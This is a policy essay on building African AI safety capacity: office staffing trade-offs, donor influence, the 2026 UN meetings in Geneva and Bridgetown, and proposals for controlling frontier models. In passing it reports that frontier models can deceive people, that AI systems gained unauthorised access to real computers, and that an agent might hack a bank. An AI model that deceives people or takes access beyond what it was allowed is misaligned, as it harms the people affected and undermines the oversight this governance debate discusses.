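A government AI safety office with ten staff might assign eight to incident reports, procurement tests and language tests, one to following frontier AI for the country's diplomats, and one to enforcing labour law at firms that supply AI companies.

If an hour of the shared work counts fully towards reducing immediate harms but only a quarter as much towards reducing existential risk, the office does as much for immediate harms as nine specialists and as much for existential risk as three. Two separate offices would need twelve people to match it, so sharing saves two salaries. The quarter is a guess, and probably too high.

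If the finance ministry halves the office's staff, the office can keep either one of its two specialists and four of the shared staff, or both specialists and three of the shared staff.

| Office | Shared staff | Diplomacy | Labour | Equivalent staff on immediate harms | Equivalent staff on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Five, without labour enforcement | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
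| Five, without diplomacy | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Five, with both | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 |

If the office has to give up a specialist, it must again choose between the agendas. Dropping labour enforcement would leave nobody to check the payslips, while dropping diplomacy would cut the office's work on existential risk by two-thirds instead of one-third.

Keeping both specialists would leave existential risk with only a quarter of a post less than dropping labour enforcement would, but each of the three shared jobs would then depend on one person. If the only language tester resigned, the tests would stop.

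A better answer is to share one of the specialists with other countries. Five countries could share a diplomatic adviser, each paying a fifth of the salary, because they would want much the same things from a treaty on frontier AI. They couldn't easily share a labour inspector, because each country has its own labour law. A country with many data workers, such as Kenya, should therefore keep its own inspector and share the adviser. Where the labour ministry already inspects outsourcing firms properly, or there are hardly any such firms, the office can keep its own adviser instead.

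Sharing saves fewer staff if the overlap is smaller. If the shared work contributed nothing to reducing existential risk, the ten-person office would have only one person working on that risk, and sharing would save no staff. Advocates of a joint institute should want to measure the overlap, which they could do by asking staff to record what their tests found and who used the results.

Even if the two agendas coincided completely, that wouldn't settle whether the money would be better spent on health care. If each person costs $30,000 a year, the ten-person office costs $300,000 a year. The best health programmes could save 60 lives with that money, at $5,000 per life.

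### A broad definition and narrow funding

Critics could say that Segun and colleagues make the agendas coincide by definition. If "safety" covers everything from electronic waste to extinction, any project counts as safety work, and nobody has to admit that one of the listed risks has no staff working on it. The definition includes existential risk, but no proposal addresses it specifically, and the Cape Town hub has begun with gender harms. An official who read the definition and saw the hub's name could wrongly conclude that somebody in Africa was testing frontier models for loss of control.

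Segun and colleagues could answer that a broad definition doesn't settle how the institute spends its money. It lets people with different worries build an institution together and decide on its programme later. An African institute could also reasonably concentrate on what foreign ones neglect, as Shock seems to want. Both answers are fair, provided the institute's leaders say openly which dangers they are leaving to others. They could publish the share of staff time that goes to each danger, which would take very little effort.

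The other complaint is that foreign donors decide what African AI safety means. According to Segun and colleagues' project page, the agenda is an output of the African Observatory on Responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance says that Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office fund the observatory. The same two donors fund the index behind the 26.8% figure, as well as the new hub, which is the first organisation to carry out part of the agenda. Matthew Smith, who co-wrote the agenda, works for the Canadian funder.

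The donors don't seem to have imposed a concern with extinction, though. Britain has its own institute for testing frontier models and could have pressed for an African copy. Instead, Emily Middleton, from Britain's technology department, spoke at the hub's launch about the digital divide, gender-based violence and unrepresentative training data. Donors may still favour immediate harms because these fit existing aid programmes. If so, they would be influencing the agenda in the opposite direction from the one critics of longtermism fear.

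Companies are the more awkward partners. The Global Center on AI Governance has worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities and a white paper on cloud policy, and with Meta on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. The AU Commission signed an agreement with Google on AI infrastructure and skills on 17 February (African Union, 2026). Google's training for data protection authorities may be excellent, but they are supposed to regulate Google and should probably learn how to do so from someone else.

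Refusing all foreign money might leave Africa without a hub. The institute could take grants from donors and refuse money from companies whose products it tests. African governments could pay for the core staff, who would decide what to test, and let donors pay for equipment and extra projects. Ten core staff at $30,000 a year each would cost each of twenty governments $15,000 a year. The hub's first three years of funding will run out in 2028, and if governments won't pay that amount, foreign donors will decide what happens next.

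## The 2026 UN meetings in Geneva and Bridgetown

An African institute could test a closed frontier model only if the developer agreed. No single African government can force an American or Chinese company to agree, but many governments acting together might. In 2026 the United Nations held two meetings where governments could discuss such access: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July and the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados, in November.

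Few African states had joined earlier talks of this kind. Computer Weekly lists Kenya among the signatories of the declaration from Britain's 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but South Africa didn't sign, according to TechCentral. At the 2024 Seoul summit, according to the UK government, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed a statement that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for example by helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

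### What the scientific panel found

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. They assess evidence but have no power to regulate. They published their preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva meeting.

According to allAfrica's summary of the report, the panel found that many developing countries depend on AI systems that they can't build, inspect, audit or adapt. AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. More than 40 sets of rules and ethical guidelines exist around the world, but hardly anyone tests whether they work.

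According to Orembo, the panel also concluded that the risks of AI fall disproportionately on the Global South because of its weak infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. This argument is convincing for fraud or a failed hospital system, but not for extinction. A poor country's particular interest in preventing extinction has to come from something else, such as its lack of any say over the companies that might cause it.

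The panel's two co-chairs emphasise different dangers. Maria Ressa, a journalist, warned before the Geneva meeting of an "information Armageddon" in which people can't tell fact from fiction. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, told UN News that scientists can't guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users. Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so that report and the panel's are not fully independent evidence about loss of control.

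### The safety session in Geneva

The Geneva organisers built the safety session around interoperability, which means making national rules compatible. For example, Ghana might accept the results of a safety test done in Singapore instead of repeating it. That would save money for a country with no laboratory, but it would commit Ghana to a test that may not have covered any Ghanaian language.

Compatibility also matters most to governments that already have rules, and many African states don't yet have even an AI strategy.

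Scientists warned that frontier models can deceive people, a middle group of countries wanted common standards, and most governments from the Global South, in Orembo's account, talked about power and capacity. A South African delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. A Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that whoever owns the AI infrastructure also produces most of the evidence about its risks.

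South Africa is the only African country whose intervention Orembo describes, so the account can't show what the continent as a whole wanted. South Africa's demand for a framework that reflects developing-country realities also doesn't settle whether immediate harms or existential risk should come first. Such a framework could concentrate on credit scoring, or it could require developers to test whether a frontier model would help someone attack a badly defended power grid.

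UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Their diplomats had two days to catch up, so it is not surprising that many of them asked for expertise before taking positions on loss of control.

### Two presidents who asked for both

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, was more specific at a September summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi. He said governments should listen carefully to the developers of the most powerful systems. The developers' warnings he listed included biological weapons, mass surveillance, job losses and systems that people may find difficult to control. He agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI companies need outside checks.

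He proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. According to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he wanted it to come with mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that strengthen as AI becomes more capable, and "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies.

Ramaphosa's speech shows that the industry's warnings have reached an African president, as Seymour might point out, but Ramaphosa didn't drop poverty or health to make room for them. He also asked for vaccine development, better diagnosis and more processing of minerals in Africa. A speech is weak evidence on whether concern about existential risk crowds out more immediate needs, but this one shows that a government can include both in one diplomatic request.

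Eight days later Ramaphosa and Kenya's president, William Ruto, were among the first leaders to sign a Finnish and Norwegian appeal, set out in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

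Ruto's signature contrasts with the view of his technology envoy, Thigo, who in February had put the chance of AI escaping control in a disastrous way at zero. Seven months later, Ruto was calling for AI to stay under "human direction, oversight and control". The July break-ins may have changed minds in the Kenyan government, since the appeal mentions AI systems that gained unauthorised access to real computers. Or Ruto may have signed because the appeal required nothing of Kenya.

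Kenya was also asking for training. At a meeting in Riyadh, Zawya reports, Kenya and Saudi Arabia urged other countries to join a UN-endorsed network of centres that build AI skills. The meeting also supported a report by Guterres on paying for such work, but the report's title refers to "voluntary" financing, so no country would have to contribute.

The first list of signatories has twenty countries and the European Commission. Kenya and South Africa are the only African countries on it, a tenth of the countries listed, although Africa has more than a quarter of the UN's members. Nigeria and Rwanda, which signed in Seoul, are not on it. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). It doesn't name the new signatories, which may include more African governments.

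Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017. Many African leaders must have been among them, but the count doesn't separate leaders who feared a catastrophe from those who feared being left behind.

A joint African position would carry more weight than the signatures of Kenya and South Africa alone. The African Union's Common African Position on AI and security was still unfinished in April. Until governments agree on it, the two countries speak only for themselves, and officials from countries such as Togo and Malawi have no agreed text to cite.

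### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda and devoted one roundtable to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. They did not plan to negotiate an agreement.

Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He told reporters it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that couldn't otherwise apply these measures (allAfrica). Gill had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. That makes a one-year deadline more realistic, but it also lets companies ignore the framework unless a country turns it into law. Guterres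 leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to follow up with governments.

Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Neither remark refers to a vote. The UN's list of expected participants includes Norwegian and Finnish ministers, an American diplomat and Chinese experts, but no African government, and the press reports quote no African delegate. The main evidence that African governments support control of frontier models is therefore still the two September signatures.

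The summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, so that each country would have at least basic computing power.

A pool of this kind could supply what Kenya's safety team seems to lack. If twenty countries each contributed $300,000, they could buy twenty used machines powerful enough for the largest open-weight models, though electricity and staff would cost extra. Each country's contribution would equal the yearly cost of the ten-person safety office described earlier.

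But chips can run any program, and start-ups and ministries would probably want to use the pool for translation apps or crop forecasts, which would help development but not safety. The countries sharing a pool could reserve a tenth of its computing time for safety tests, though testers still couldn't use it to examine closed models.

Poor countries are also badly prepared for an attack. Gill cited the World Bank's figure of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. There are about 25 low-income countries, most of them African, so at least three-quarters of them must have no team. A response team would help against both ordinary gangs of fraudsters and AI agents developed elsewhere, so it is one of the better uses of any new money.

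### One agenda or two lists

Mottley made the best argument in Bridgetown for joining the two agendas. She said safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, Xinhua's Chinese service). Her argument holds for harms that arise inside a country, but less so for loss of control over an AI system in a foreign laboratory.

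The proposals can be compared by who would have to act, when, and with what money.

| Proposal | Who should act | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa's evaluation mechanism | BRICS governments | None reported | Investment in poorer countries' AI, no sum reported |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | AI companies, governments, regional organisations | None | None |
| Guterres's risk framework | UN members | One year | A separate global fund, no sum reported |
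| Regional computing pools | Governments, companies, philanthropies | None reported | No sum reported |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Governments, companies, financial institutions, foundations | None reported | More investment, no sum reported |

The two agendas overlap on independent testing. Guterres wants evaluators to examine advanced models and wants every country to be able to check AI in its own conditions. The scientific panel supported this in a briefing paper the day before the summit, recommending that countries test systems in their own languages. One programme could pay for both kinds of testing.

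Otherwise, the proposals mostly include both agendas without making either depend on the other. Governments could adopt every control on frontier models without funding any African testers, or supply Africa with chips without adopting any controls. Ramaphosa came closest to linking the two with the word "simultaneous", but he proposed no penalty if the money failed to arrive.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how to tie obligations to support more firmly. It makes poorer countries' ability to meet their obligations depend on richer countries providing finance and technology. Rich countries had a reason to pay, because continued use of the chemicals in poorer countries would have damaged the ozone layer.

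African governments have less to bargain with over AI, since they have no frontier models to give up. They do have 54 votes at the UN, and the founders of a new international institution would want those votes to make it look legitimate. African states would first have to agree among themselves, but they could then offer their support on condition that a fixed share of the institution's budget, perhaps 10%, pays for testing in countries without a laboratory.

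### Who gains from control

Control arguably protects poorer states, because they would suffer in a global disaster too, have the fewest defences against a smaller one, and can't supervise the developers themselves. If an international body tested a model properly and published the results, Zambia could use them free of charge.

Opponents argue that control would entrench the countries and companies that already have the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an uncomfortable precedent. It let five countries keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have them. South Africa dismantled its own bombs before it joined, so it has good reason to examine the terms of any agreement on AI carefully.

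The objection is weaker against the text that Ruto and Ramaphosa signed. Mandatory testing of frontier models would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies, and if it slowed them, everyone else would have more time to catch up. The signatories don't ask any country to give up building its own models, and they say stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

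The details could still work against Africans. An evaluation that costs $5 million would be trivial for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up in Nairobi, so the rules should exempt models well below the frontier. The appeal also calls for "qualified" evaluators without specifying who decides which evaluators qualify. If the existing safety institutes decide, African testers could keep checking translations while others run the tests, as Adan and colleagues say happened to Kenya.

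A more basic problem is that control may not happen at all. Neither the United States nor China was on the first list of signatories. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026), a column in a Moroccan outlet, compares the appeal with the ban on anti-personnel mines. Finland joined the ban in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines. It has since left, and its army now wants to buy a million more. President Alexander Stubb, one of the appeal's two sponsors, justified leaving by pointing to Russia, which never joined. An American or Chinese president could use the same argument about AI.

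Ramaphosa's plan would at least involve China, a BRICS member, but not the United States. South Africa would therefore need both routes, and probably a third to engage Washington.

Governments may be able to influence foreign companies by setting conditions on access to their markets, even without the consent of the companies' own governments. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit that developers should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before they can sell their products. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed this separate declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as a commitment to AI that is safe, secure and "widely available to all". African governments would have little influence by themselves, because the whole continent accounts for under 3%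 of the world economy, but they would have far more if they adopted the same conditions as the European Union.

Mottley wanted conditions of sale too. She said a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. The switch would not stop an agent attacking from a server abroad, so the demand for compensation matters as well.

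A government could also misuse the switch. Uganda's government cut off the internet around the 2021 election, and a ruler who can turn off every chatbot in the country may be tempted to do so when people ask about the vote count. The law could let a minister turn a model off immediately but require a judge to approve the decision within 48 hours.
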